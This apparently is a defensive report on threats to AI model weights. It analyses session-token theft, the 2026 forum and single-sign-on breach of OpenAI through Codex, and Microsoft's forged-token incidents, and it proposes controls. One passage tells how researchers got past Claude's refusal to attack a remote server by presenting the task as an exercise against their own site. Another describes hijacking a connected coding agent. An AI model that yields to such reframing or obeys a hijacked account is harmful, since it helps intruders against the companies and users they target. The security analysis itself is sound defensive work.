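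The engineer's regular job included generating access tokens for CircleCI's live systems. According to the company's technology chief in Help Net Security's *CircleCI breach post-mortem* (2023), the attackers used this privilege to reach customers' tokens and keys. A stolen session is much more useful to an attacker if it can create new credentials, because those may still work after the session expires. The permission to create credentials for weight storage therefore needs at least as much protection as the permission to read the weights.

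The attackers copied data that was encrypted in storage, but they also extracted the encryption keys. Encryption at rest protects a disk stolen from a data centre, but it does much less against an intruder acting as an employee for whom the system decrypts files.

### Copying the token or working through the laptop

Malware on an engineer's laptop can use an open session by copying its token to another computer or by working through the laptop itself.

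Infostealers are malware that copies passwords, cookies and similar data and sends them to the attacker. Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026) explains that the malware usually reads cookies from the files and memory where browsers keep them, and the attackers then bundle and sell them. Cookies are often valid for a long time, so attackers have time to find a buyer. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) notes that such malware can also wait for the user to log in to new accounts.

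To work through the laptop, an attacker or a program acting for him must stay connected. Anomali, a security vendor, describes Mac malware that lets its operator control the mouse, keyboard and navigation of a browser that is already logged in. The operator doesn't need to move the cookie off the laptop, although this malware can copy cookies too.

If a thief uses a copied token on his own computer, the cloud's logs show an unfamiliar address and perhaps an unfamiliar system. He can carry on after the engineer shuts her laptop, until the token expires or someone revokes it. If he works through her laptop instead, the requests come from her usual computer and address, but he has to stop when she shuts it or someone removes the malware.

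Safe's attackers evidently copied tokens. Requests in the developer's name came from the addresses of ExpressVPN, a service that hides its users' location. They also carried a label associated with Kali Linux, a system built for security testing, although the developer worked on a Mac. The attackers kept the developer's hours, which disguised the timing, but a company that checked its logs could have seen both the addresses and the label.

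### What device-bound sessions, short sessions and device checks prevent

A device-bound session makes a copied token useless, or nearly so, on any other computer. Google's version for Chrome is called Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC). After the login, Chrome creates a key pair on the computer. On Windows, it protects the private key with a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, according to Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*. The website keeps the public key and issues cookies that expire quickly. Before the website renews a cookie, Chrome has to sign a fresh challenge with the private key, which proves that the session is still on the same device. A thief who has copied the cookie can't sign the challenge, so the copy soon stops working.

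Google announced Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in April 2024. Rubery gives Chrome 145 as the first version to offer it on Windows, while Ackerman and colleagues, writing on 9 April 2026, say it became publicly available in Chrome 146, with a Mac version to follow. On 28 May 2026, Google made it generally available and switched it on by default for Windows users of Google Workspace, its office software, according to *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Google appropriately claims only that it "reduces the risk of session theft" even with malware on the device.

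Chrome can use DBSC only on websites that support it. DBSC also covers only browser cookies, so the credential that a command-line tool saves on the laptop needs its own binding. Google Cloud recommends both passkeys and device-bound sessions in its discussion of UNC4899, which has used stolen credentials and cookies against weaker kinds of MFA.

Short sessions, which leave the buyer of a stolen token little time to use it, are a simpler measure. Against an attacker who remains on the laptop, however, a short session mainly forces him to keep collecting. Safe's 12-hour limit shows this. A token from 5 February could not have lasted until 19 February, so the attackers probably took a new one after the developer logged in again, perhaps on many days. (Elastic also thinks they may have established a separate foothold inside the AWS account, where investigators found the attackers' control traffic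 on 17 February.)

Device checks make the cloud service refuse requests from computers the company doesn't manage. A computer usually proves that it is managed with a certificate whose private key it cannot export, and the company may also require up-to-date software and active malware protection. If the service had checked every request this way, it would probably have blocked those that came to Safe's account through ExpressVPN. A check only at login would have helped much less, because the attackers used a session that was already logged in.

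None of these measures does much against malware that works through the laptop. The security chip keeps the private key secret, but it signs when the browser asks, so an attacker who controls the browser can get it to sign. The certificate is also genuine, because the computer belongs to the company. A check on the computer's health depends on the company's software noticing the infection, and in CircleCI's case the antivirus did not. According to Elastic, Apple's security framework cannot see inside containers, and protection software tends to ignore Docker reading sensitive files because developers' normal work looks the same.

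Binding the session still forces the attacker to stay on a computer that the company manages. He has to move any large file he wants through that computer and probably through the company's network. This gives the company more chances to notice him than if he had copied the token to his own server.

### How much fits into one session

Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. Its weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection, transferring them takes 8,000 seconds, about 2 hours 13 minutes. The transfer takes twice as long with two bytes per parameter and half as long with half a byte, a common compressed size.

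At the same speed, a 12-hour session (43,200 seconds) could transfer 43,200 × 1 ÷ 8 = 5,400 gigabytes, or 5.4 terabytes, which is more than five copies of the model. The table gives the same calculation for shorter sessions, assuming that the transfer uses the whole connection throughout.

| Session length | Data at 1 gigabit per second | Sessions needed for 1 terabyte | Data at 10 gigabits per second | Sessions needed for 1 terabyte |
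|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 5.4 TB | 1 | 54 TB | 1 |
| 1 hour | 450 GB | 3 | 4.5 TB | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 112.5 GB | 9 | 1.125 TB | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 37.5 GB | 27 | 375 GB | 3 |

On a slow connection, cutting the session from 12 hours to 15 minutes splits one theft into nine, each of which needs a valid token. This is a real obstacle for someone who holds a single copied token, but a small one for malware that can collect the next token as soon as the laptop renews it. At 10 gigabits per second, one 15-minute session is long enough for the whole theft. Shorter sessions therefore limit how much data a thief can take only if something else limits the speed.

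The calculation also shows why a security team can't rely on noticing the intruder in time. CircleCI took 13 days to notice anything suspicious, and Safe's attackers had 17 days between the infection and the theft. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* says that stolen session tokens and careful timing kept them hidden until the money was gone. Two hours is short by comparison, so an alert on bulk copying has to block the transfer too, as with the three-minute export at Cloudflare.

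### Keeping malware off the laptop, and the weights off it too

The most direct protection is a workstation on which it is hard for malware to run. It runs only approved programs, and engineers use it only for sensitive work, with no personal email, chat, or projects downloaded from strangers. Safe already limited infrastructure access to a few developers and kept source code separate from infrastructure management, but a developer ran an outside project on a laptop that held live credentials for the company's cloud.

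Engineers need to run unfamiliar code, and a rule that forbids it will drive them to other machines. It is better to give them an ordinary laptop for that code and a second, restricted computer for weights. Files should not pass freely between the two. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in another cryptocurrency theft in 2025, a file was transferred directly from an employee's personal device to a work device, and the attackers then moved into the company's cloud. Google attributes that theft to UNC4899 with moderate confidence.

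A company can also require a fresh touch of the security key for each sensitive action. The server ties a new challenge to that action and waits for a valid signature before performing it, so a signature for reading a log file can't authorize copying the weights. Malware on the laptop has to wait for the engineer's touch each time, which limits how often it can act and gives her a chance to question why the key is blinking.

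A plain security key has no screen, so it cannot show an engineer that her browser is displaying one action and submitting another. Bybit's signers had hardware devices that showed some of the true details, and they still approved the theft. A readable message on a separate device, such as "copy 1 TB from weight storage to an outside address", would be much easier to check than a string of transaction data, but it would only work if such requests were rare enough for people to read them.

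A company can avoid much of this problem by never sending the file to the laptop. Most people who work with a model need only its answers, its test scores, or measurements of its internal workings. They can get these from a server that loads the weights and returns only the results, so their roles need no permission to read the file. Malware on such an engineer's laptop can then make only the requests that her role permits. The company can also limit the output rate so that an attacker cannot extract the weights a little at a time through the results.

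This works only if the interface is narrow. If engineers can submit any code they like to a server that can read the weights, malware could submit code in an engineer's name to read them. The accounts of the people who maintain the server also become the ones worth attacking. For those accounts, and for the rare occasions when a person needs to copy the file, the remaining safeguard is to require a second person's approval.

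### Two-person authorization

Under two-person authorization, an engineer who needs to copy weights to a new data centre would submit a request that names the file, the destination, the reason and a time limit. A colleague would review it on her own computer, log in with her own key, and approve or reject it. If she approved it, the storage system would allow only that copy, and only until the time limit. Malware on the first engineer's laptop could submit a request, but the copy would still need the colleague's approval.

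The approver must not depend on the same things as the requester. At Bybit at least three people approved the payment, and all of them relied on what Safe's altered web page displayed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each signer independently has a 10 percent chance of approving a false payment. Three signers would all be fooled with a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. Now let s be the chance that something they all rely on, such as the page, has been falsified so well that everyone approves. With n signers, each fooled with probability q, the risk becomes

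P = s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

For s = 2 percent and three signers, P is about 2.1 percent, more than twenty times the earlier figure. Adding a fourth signer reduces it only to about 2.0 percent. The company would gain much more by giving one approver a separate view of the request that comes straight from the storage system, not through the requester's laptop or a shared web page.

The number of requests matters too. In Google Cloud's account of UNC4899, employees at one victim rejected or ignored every login request that the attackers triggered. But those requests were presumably unexpected, and a colleague who approves forty routine copies a day would be easier to fool. Nobody can approve every read that training jobs and inference servers make with machine credentials. The two-person rule works best for actions that should be rare, such as copying weights to a new place, letting a person read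 the file, creating a machine credential that can read it, or changing the rule itself.

Safe also required several colleagues to review changes to its live systems, but the attackers replaced a file in storage anyway. Elastic notes that Safe's process for releasing its website is not public, but the most likely explanation is that the review applied to the normal release process, while the developer's session could write to the storage directly. A company that wants two people to approve any copying of its weights has to make the storage system itself enforce the rule, because an intruder with a valid session has no reason to go through a separate review process.

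## OpenAI, July 2026: a flaw in the single sign-on system

Unlike the thieves at Safe, who needed malware on a developer's laptop, three researchers reached OpenAI's internal code in July 2026 without compromising any employee's computer. They broke into the company's public discussion forum, and a flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on system let them move from there into the ChatGPT accounts of employees who had logged in to the forum.

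C5N's *Hackearon cuentas de OpenAI con ayuda de Claude* names the three as Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the security startup Hacktron AI. They reported their findings through OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Most of the public detail comes from Hacktron, which benefits from a striking story. OpenAI has backed up the core of Hacktron's account by fixing the login flaw and paying for the report, but according to The Hacker News, OpenAI has not publicly described the flaw.

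### From the forum to the code in under 72 hours

The forum, community.openai.com, runs on Discourse software and has a "Sign in with OpenAI" button. According to Plumb's *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026), which quotes Hacktron's write-up, the button drew the researchers to the forum because a site that shares a login with ChatGPT might offer a way into ChatGPT. On 25 July they uploaded a manipulated image that an outdated library on the forum's server mishandled, which let them run commands on the server.

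Hacktron found a separate misconfiguration in OpenAI's login system: anyone who controlled the forum's server could take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in to the forum. Without this flaw, a break-in at the forum would normally have exposed only the forum's data. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which reads and changes code on a user's instructions. One of the employees had connected Codex to OpenAI's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code.

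The researchers told Codex to open a pull request, a proposed change that someone must accept before it takes effect, in the internal repository openai/openai. Dünya's *Üç araştırmacı Claude ile OpenAI’nin sistemine girdi* reports that the pull request concerned a documentation file. The researchers then stopped and reported what they had found, less than 72 hours after their first discovery.

### What the forum was entitled to receive

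OpenAI is the identity provider, and the forum relies on what OpenAI sends it. A login error quoted in a Discourse support thread, *OIDC Error for OpenAI Discourse forum*, shows that the forum uses OpenID Connect. Obsidian Security describes this as one of the most widely used single sign-on protocols, built on OAuth, the standard also used for the stolen Drift tokens. OpenAI's set-up may differ in detail, but a typical login works as follows.

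1. The user clicks the button, and the forum sends her browser to OpenAI's login page. The request names the forum, the address to return to, and the scopes, which are the kinds of information or access that the forum wants.
2. She logs in at OpenAI. If she has a security key, she touches it here. If her browser already has an open OpenAI session, she may not need to do anything.
3. OpenAI sends her browser back to the forum with a short-lived code.
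4. The forum's server passes the code to OpenAI, together with a secret that proves it is the forum, and receives an ID token and an access token.
5. The forum checks the ID token, a signed statement of who logged in, and opens a session of its own.

The access token is a delegated token that lets the forum fetch information about the user from OpenAI. A forum needs very little, perhaps her name, email address and account ID. OpenAI's help page for a related feature, *Sign in with ChatGPT*, describes a similarly narrow use of "identity information" from a ChatGPT account, to open or link an account elsewhere.

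The table shows what each piece of data ought to open.

| Data | Who should accept it | What it should open |
|---|---|---|
| ID token issued for the forum | The forum | Nothing further; it states who logged in |
| Access token issued to the forum | OpenAI's profile service | Her name and email address |
| The forum's session token | The forum | Her forum account |
| ChatGPT session token | ChatGPT and Codex | Her conversations, her coding agent and everything she has connected to them |

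Two fields in a token keep these rows apart. The audience names the service that the token is meant for, and the scope lists what its holder may do there. A service should act on a request only if

signature valid, and not expired, and audience = this service, and action within scope.

The first two conditions show that the token is genuine and current, but only the last two stop a token issued for one service from working at another.

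### What was wrong with the tokens

According to C5N, the credentials created by signing in to the forum had excessive permissions that also gave access to the user's ChatGPT and Codex accounts. At least two mistakes could have caused this. OpenAI's login system may have given the forum tokens with too wide an audience or scope, or ChatGPT may have accepted any valid OpenAI token without checking which service it was for. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, if either did.

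Press accounts differ on how the researchers used the flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* says they took session tokens from the forum's database and used them to impersonate an employee. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that tokens obtained through the forum also gave access to ChatGPT and GitHub. According to Plumb, Hacktron attributes the takeover to the misconfigured login system and says the researchers reached GitHub through Codex. 李's *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了”* reports that Hacktron explicitly treats the login flaw as OpenAI's own and separate from the one in Discourse.

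Hacktron's account is the better one to follow because its researchers did the work. It is also consistent with tokens having passed through the forum's server, as they do in any login of this kind. Deleting stored tokens after each login would not have been enough, because an intruder who controls the server can wait for the next person to sign in. The fix has to come from the login system, which decides what a forum token can open.

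The victims had already signed in to a genuine OpenAI page, so they had nothing to click when the researchers worked from the forum's server. Unlike the intruders at Microsoft in 2023, the researchers did not have to forge a token. A security key checks the address of the sign-in page, but the address was correct and the forum was a legitimate recipient of the result, so an employee who logged in with a security key would have been as exposed as one who used a password.

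The flaw also made the security of ChatGPT accounts depend on the weakest site that shared the login. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 services rely on one identity provider and that an intruder has a 2 percent chance of breaking into each one in a given year. If each token works at only one service, a given ChatGPT account has a 2 percent chance of being exposed by a break-in. If a token from any service opens ChatGPT, and the user has signed in to all 20, the chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. A company usually guards its main product better than its forum, so the real gap could be wider.

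### The coding agent was already connected

The employee's conversations alone would have given the researchers private information and perhaps some confidential plans. Codex also gave them access to the code, because a user who connects it to GitHub gives it delegated access to her repositories there. According to BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise*, submitting a prompt for a repository starts a "cloud task", which carries the prompt, the branch of the code and an identifier for the working environment. Anyone who controls the account can submit that prompt. GitHub then receives a request from an application it has approved, so it does not ask for a security key.

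Hacktron's researchers gave instructions to the agent that held Codex's GitHub token, so they never needed the token itself. The agent's requests came from its usual IP addresses. Accepting a token only from its owner's known addresses would therefore not have stopped the researchers, though it would probably have stopped the Drift thief.

Connections other than Codex were also at risk. Hacktron wrote that its theoretical reach through such accounts was "huge, including GitHub, Slack and emails", because people connect many services to ChatGPT and Codex. 李 also lists Outlook, Gmail and Google Drive. Hacktron did not test these.

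Others have found different ways to get the same kind of access. The Hacker News reported in June 2026 that codexui-android, a working tool with more than 29,000 downloads a week, had been sending its users' Codex login tokens to an attacker's server for a month. In July it described a flaw, since fixed, that could have let one click on a genuine-looking ChatGPT link create an agent with an employee's access and its approvals switched off. Zenity Labs, which found the flaw, reported no theft through it, but the codexui-android case shows that criminals already want these accounts.

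OpenAI keeps the code of many projects in one large repository, a monorepo, which helps engineers and agents work across projects. But the monorepo also increased how much a single account could read. GitHub sets read permissions for a whole repository, as Plumb explains, so an account that needs one folder can read every folder.

### How far the researchers went

Hacktron says it did not read OpenAI's source code or test how much further it could go. According to C5N, OpenAI's later review found limited reads of metadata and commits (records of past changes). Both statements may be true, because an agent has to fetch something from a repository before it can propose a change to it. But Hacktron's statement covers only what its researchers chose to look at, not everything the agent accessed.

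It is also unclear how many accounts the researchers took over. The Hacker News reports that they took over several employees' accounts, while Rai, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports one. Both may be right if the researchers took over several and used one to reach the code.

OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report. It revoked the affected sessions, according to C5N, and reviewed internal permissions, according to Dünya. On 1 September it paid Hacktron 6,500 dollars, which it said "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". OpenAI's bounty programme did not cover testing the forum. Discourse published a security notice on 28 July, rated the image flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and strengthened the isolation of its image processing.

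Dünya concludes that there is no evidence that anyone took model weights. This is reasonable because the researchers stopped at the repository, and code repositories are unlikely to hold weights. GitHub rejects ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes, which is about a ten-thousandth of the size of the 1-terabyte model in the earlier example.

Access to source code can still help an intruder reach the weights. Repositories often contain credentials left in files. The Hacker News reported in May 2026 that malware on two OpenAI employees' devices had copied "limited credential material" from the company's internal source repositories. An intruder who reads enough code also learns where the weights are stored, which programs load them and which machine credentials those programs use.

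Changing the code would be more direct. A few lines added to a program that already reads the weights could send them elsewhere. Those lines would become part of the program only if a reviewer missed them, and nobody accepted Hacktron's pull request. In many companies, though, a pull request starts automated tests before anyone has reviewed it, and the tests run on build servers that hold their own machine credentials. It is not public whether OpenAI's repository worked this way.

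### What the AI contributed, and the price

The researchers used Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, mainly to turn the image flaw into a working attack. They first gave Claude Opus 4.8 the version of the image library that the server used, and it found that several published security fixes were missing. It then had trouble, over several sessions, writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw. 李 reports that its attempts were unreliable because of a standard defence that randomises where a program's data sits in memory.

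Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. The model produced a working exploit on the researchers' own equipment within hours, then adapted it to the type of processor and memory management that Discourse uses. It refused at first to write an attack on a remote server. The researchers then presented the task as a hacking exercise against their own Discourse site, and the model succeeded after four hours. The next day they used the resulting attack against OpenAI's forum.

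The hackers used a version of Claude slightly different from the public one. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that Anthropic makes it available to "qualified cybersecurity practitioners", and Tom's Hardware says that it relaxes some restrictions on hacking. Tom's Hardware also says that people carried out the rest of the attack by hand, and Plumb says that the hackers themselves had the idea of going through the forum's login button. The model therefore removed the need for a specialist in memory errors, but reaching employees' accounts still depended on someone noticing how OpenAI's services trusted one another.

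Hacktron says that the attack on OpenAI and Discourse took an agent a few days and its own staff a few hours. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) puts the cost at less than 3,000 dollars in model fees. But Hacktron, quoted by TechRadar, gave that figure for a two-month project in which three researchers used the same image flaw against several companies, including Slack, Zoom and Meta, so OpenAI's share was presumably smaller. The figure leaves out the researchers' pay and years of experience, which would make up most of the cost for anyone starting from nothing.

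In the same project, Hacktron sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the companies' image processors, and it knows of only one company, Shopify, that noticed. This is Hacktron's own account, and other companies may have noticed without telling it. 李 also points out that most of the published technical detail and vendor confirmation concerns OpenAI, so the claims about other companies have less support.

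### Controls that would have held

Patching the image library, or processing uploads in an isolated program, would have stopped this attack at the forum. Both are worth doing, but another flaw in the forum could still lead to the same result. Controls designed for an intruder who has already taken over the forum's server are more useful.

The most complete remedy is to give each token a narrow audience. The login system would give the forum a token that only the profile service accepts, and ChatGPT and Codex would reject any token that doesn't name them. This protects customers as well as employees, since the flaw put anyone who had signed in to the forum at risk. Every service has to make this check, because one that skips it would accept tokens meant for the others. Tying the token to the forum's server, as device-bound sessions tie a cookie to one laptop, would add little here, because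 the intruder was on that server.

OpenAI could also have kept employees' work accounts out of the public login. Staff would post on the forum from separate accounts with nothing connected to them, and their work accounts would accept only logins from an internal identity provider that requires a security key. A misconfigured forum token would then have led the researchers to an account that could only post messages. This measure wouldn't protect customers, and it could fail unnoticed if employees connected internal services to their personal accounts, so the code host would have to refuse connections from accounts that the company doesn't manage.

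If Codex had required the employee to sign each task in an internal repository with a fresh touch of their security key, the researchers could have typed a prompt but not approved it, even with access to the account. One touch per task is tolerable for an engineer who starts ten tasks a day, but it doesn't work for agents that start tasks on a schedule or in response to other agents. Those agents need their own credentials with much smaller permissions.

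Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania whom Plumb interviewed, advises companies to start by asking what an agent's credential allows it to read and change, and whether it can reach stored secrets. An agent that uses an employee's credentials can do everything she can, but one with its own identity can be limited to reading two repositories. GitHub lets a company restrict an application to selected repositories and issues it tokens that expire after an hour. The short expiry would not have hindered Hacktron, though, because the agent obtains another token for its next task.

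GitHub can also require other people's approval before a change becomes part of the code. That would have kept a malicious pull request out, but it doesn't limit what the agent reads, and in a monorepo the agent can read everything. Avakian recommends putting code in separate repositories when it belongs to different levels of trust. An AI developer would most obviously move the code that handles weights, and the configuration of the storage that holds them, out of the monorepo. Engineers would lose some of the convenience of a monorepo, and their agents would need explicit permission to work on that code.

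## Microsoft, 2023: forged logins made with a stolen signing key

The researchers who reached OpenAI's code used tokens that OpenAI's login system had issued to real employees. In 2023 an espionage group made its own tokens with a stolen Microsoft signing key. It read the email of senior American officials and others for at least six weeks, without needing a password, security key or session from any of them. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government convened to study major breaches.

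### How a provider signs tokens, and what its key can do

A phishing-resistant login typically involves two signatures. The engineer's security key makes the first, which only the identity provider checks. The provider then makes the second with its own private key, called the signing key. Mail, storage and other services check this second signature.

1. The provider writes a message M, which names the user, the provider, the service the token is for, and the time it expires.
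2. It signs M with its signing key k. The token is M ‖ Sign(k, M).
3. It publishes the matching public key K in a list that any service can download.
4. A service that receives a token finds K in the list and uses it to verify the signature on M.
5. If the signature is good and the other entries in M are acceptable, the service treats the sender as the user named in M.

The service never has to contact the provider. Sophos explains that this design saves the provider from having to share and update a list of every valid token across different networks. The drawback is that a service cannot tell whether the provider issued a token it receives.

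Anyone who holds k can therefore write M himself, with any user and any expiry time, and the signature will be valid. His tokens still work if the user changes her password, replaces her security key or logs out everywhere, because step 4 doesn't use any of those things. He also leaves no login in the provider's records. The provider can stop him only by withdrawing K, and every service then has to discard its saved copy.

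A thief with one engineer's security key can get into only that engineer's accounts, but a thief with the signing key can log in as anyone whose services trust K.

### A consumer key from 2016

Microsoft runs one identity system for consumer accounts, such as Outlook.com accounts, and another, now called Entra ID, for companies and governments. The group had a consumer signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped after a replacement contributed to a large cloud outage. It had no alert for keys that were too old, so this one still worked in 2023.

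A consumer key should have opened only consumer mail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it also opened business mail. In September 2018 the company began to publish the public keys of both systems in one list, for applications that serve both kinds of customer. Its code library verified a token's signature but didn't check whether the key belonged to the right system. The mail service switched to the shared list in 2022, and its developers assumed that the library did the whole check. In terms of the steps above, the service should have required

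signature valid under K, and K belongs to the system that manages this account,

but it tested only the first half. The flaw in OpenAI's login may have been of the same family, since there too a genuine signature opened something it was not meant for. With both the key and the flaw, the group could get into essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's business mail service.

Microsoft (2023) also released updated libraries for its customers, whose own applications might have skipped the same check. The Board notes that the key could have given access to other applications that relied on Microsoft's identity system, including some made by other companies. Microsoft believes that the group kept to a few targets to reduce the risk of detection.

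### Who was behind it and whose mail they read

Microsoft called the group Storm-0558 at the time and now calls it Antique Typhoon. In a July 2023 technical analysis, Microsoft assessed with moderate confidence that the group is based in China, and noted that it worked mostly from eight to five, Monday to Friday, China time. The Board describes the group as affiliated with the People's Republic of China. Google's analysts linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 with the group behind Operation Aurora (the 2009 intrusions at Google and other companies) and with the 2011 theft of secrets from RSA, which made login devices. If those links are right, these people had been looking for ways to compromise the systems behind logins for more than a decade.

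The first known access was on 15 May 2023, but standard logs went back only 30 days, so the group may have got in earlier. It got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 personal accounts linked to them. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the Secretary of State travelled to Beijing.

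### The State Department's alert

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid for a more expensive licence that included a log of each mailbox access. Its analysts had used this log to learn which applications normally opened which mailboxes, and written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when the pattern changed. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the several alerts it raised on 16 June 2023 could have been innocent, but the analysts investigated them and called Microsoft the same day.

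The State Department detected the intrusion about three days after 13 June, the date of the earliest mailbox access it reported to the FBI. The Commerce Department, which did not have the log that State had used, heard from Microsoft on 23 June about an intrusion that had started by 6 June. Commerce then got the log, but only for activity from that day on, because Microsoft had not collected the earlier data.

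Microsoft's investigators at first assumed that malware was stealing genuine tokens from the victims' devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspected the same thing and spent two days collecting devices. Microsoft's investigators changed their minds when they found that the intruder's access did not match any token in Microsoft's login records, and on 26 June they identified the consumer key.

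The sources disagree on when Microsoft shut the group out. In the Board's timeline, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, which is hard to reconcile with a discovery on 26 June. Microsoft's analysis describes a series of blocks from 26 June to 3 July. Almost as soon as the key stopped working, the group tried phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. Phishing-resistant login would help at that point. This is a clearer example than any at Cloudflare of one attacker switching methods, though here the switch was towards phishing.

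### How the key got out

Microsoft has never established how or when the group got the key. In September 2023 it said that a system that signed consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, known as a crash dump. By this account, the dump mistakenly included the key, and staff moved the dump to the ordinary corporate network, where the group later reached it through an engineer's account.

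By November 2023 Microsoft had told the Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still a mistake of this general kind. In April 2025 its security chief, Charlie Bell, referred to the methods "that we suspect the actor used", according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025).

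The compromise of the engineer's account is better documented. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a networking company, in 2020 and gave corporate credentials to one of Affirmed's engineers, whose device the group had probably already compromised. Between April and August 2021, the group captured an authentication token and replayed it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as that engineer, then looked for information about identity systems. Microsoft has no direct evidence that this is how the group got the key.

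Microsoft says that staff who worked on its production systems already had to use hardware devices for login, along with restricted workstations and dedicated accounts, but the group still got the key. If the leading hypothesis is right, staff moved the key outside those controls by mistake, so nobody had to defeat them. It is also still unclear whether the group took other keys.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Its strongest argument is that each protection it recommends was already in use at one or more of the major cloud providers. Google, for example, had moved as far as possible to stateful tokens. With these, the provider records every token it issues and looks up each one it receives, so a forged token fails even if its signature is valid. The Board adds that this doesn't work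 for outside services that rely on a provider's tokens, because they can't check the provider's records. An AI developer that runs its own storage but relies on a provider's login service can't check those records either.

### The Entra ID flaw of 2025

Two years later, Dirk-jan Mollema found that he could become an administrator at almost any of Microsoft's business customers without stealing a key. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes the flaw, CVE-2025-55241, which had two parts.

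One was the Actor token, an undocumented token that Microsoft's services used among themselves. Exchange, for instance, would request one to act for a user at another service. Entra ID signed the Actor token, which lasted 24 hours. Exchange then placed it inside a second, unsigned token that named the user, so anyone holding an Actor token could put any user's name in the outer token.

The other part was the Azure AD Graph, an old interface for managing Entra ID. Microsoft calls each customer's separate area a tenant. The interface did not check that the Actor token came from the same tenant as the user named in the outer token. Mollema requested an Actor token in his own test tenant, changed the tenant number in the outer token, and received another tenant's data.

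An attacker would have needed the victim's tenant number, which is public, and an internal number for one of its users. Microsoft assigned these internal numbers in sequence, so Mollema estimates that guessing one would have taken minutes to hours. The attacker could then have listed the administrators and acted as one of them. Administrators can create accounts, change login rules, and grant themselves rights over anything the company keeps in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. For an AI developer, that could include its model weights.

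The tokens bypassed Conditional Access, the rules a customer uses to require a phishing-resistant login or a company laptop for access. Customers had no setting that would have protected them. If the attacker only read data, neither requesting nor using the tokens left any trace in the victim's logs. Changes usually did leave a record, which paired the administrator's name with that of a Microsoft product such as Exchange, and Mollema published a search for this unusual combination.

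Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. This is somewhat reassuring, because Microsoft could see more than its customers could, but customers could not confirm this for reads. Mollema tested only tenants he had access to. He reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had a fix in place worldwide three days later.

### What a developer can keep in its own hands

A developer that uses an outside identity provider can't protect the provider's signing key or repair its code, but it can decide how much access the provider's tokens give to the weight store. The table compares some ways to do this, assuming an attacker can forge any of those tokens.

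| What the weight store requires | What the forger still needs | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| A valid token from the provider | Nothing | None |
| Two approvals, both logged in through the provider | Nothing; he forges two people | Delay for every copy |
| A touch of a security key that the developer's own gateway checks | An employee's key and her touch | A second register of keys to maintain |
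| A decryption key held in the developer's own hardware | A request that the hardware will accept | Specialist equipment, and a risk of locking oneself out |
| A request from a short list of servers, each with its own key | Control of one of those servers | Less flexible work, and more machinery to keep running |

The second row matters because two-person authorization is the usual defense against a compromised employee. In the formula used for the Bybit theft, P = s + (1 − s) × qⁿ, a forged token makes s the chance that the provider fails, and adding approvers does not reduce s.

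The developer can require a second authorization, outside the provider, by registering its engineers' security keys directly with a gateway in front of the storage. Engineers can use the same devices they use to log in to the provider, since each device makes a separate key pair for each site. Each time someone tries to copy the weights, the gateway sends a challenge and checks the response against its own list of keys. The main difficulty is replacing lost keys. If the developer replaces a key for anyone who can log in through the provider, the forger can ask for a replacement too. The engineer therefore has to come in person or have a colleague vouch for her in a way that doesn't rely on the provider's login.

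A hardware security module is a device that uses a key without releasing it. The developer can encrypt a 1-terabyte model with a 32-byte data key and have the module encrypt only that small key, so speed is rarely a problem. But if the module decrypts for anybody with a valid token, it will also decrypt for the forger, as CircleCI's systems did for an intruder in an employee's session. The module needs its own check, such as requiring two operators' security keys or proof of which server is making the request. If the developer loses both the module and its backups, it can no longer decrypt the weights.

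Microsoft has put its own signing keys in such hardware, a move it announced in September 2024 along with automatic key replacement. Microsoft (2025) reports that it then moved the consumer signing service to machines that shield their memory. By November 2025, it had done the same for about 95% of Entra ID's signing machines. These changes make a signing key much harder to copy, but they would not have stopped Mollema, whose tokens carried a genuine signature.

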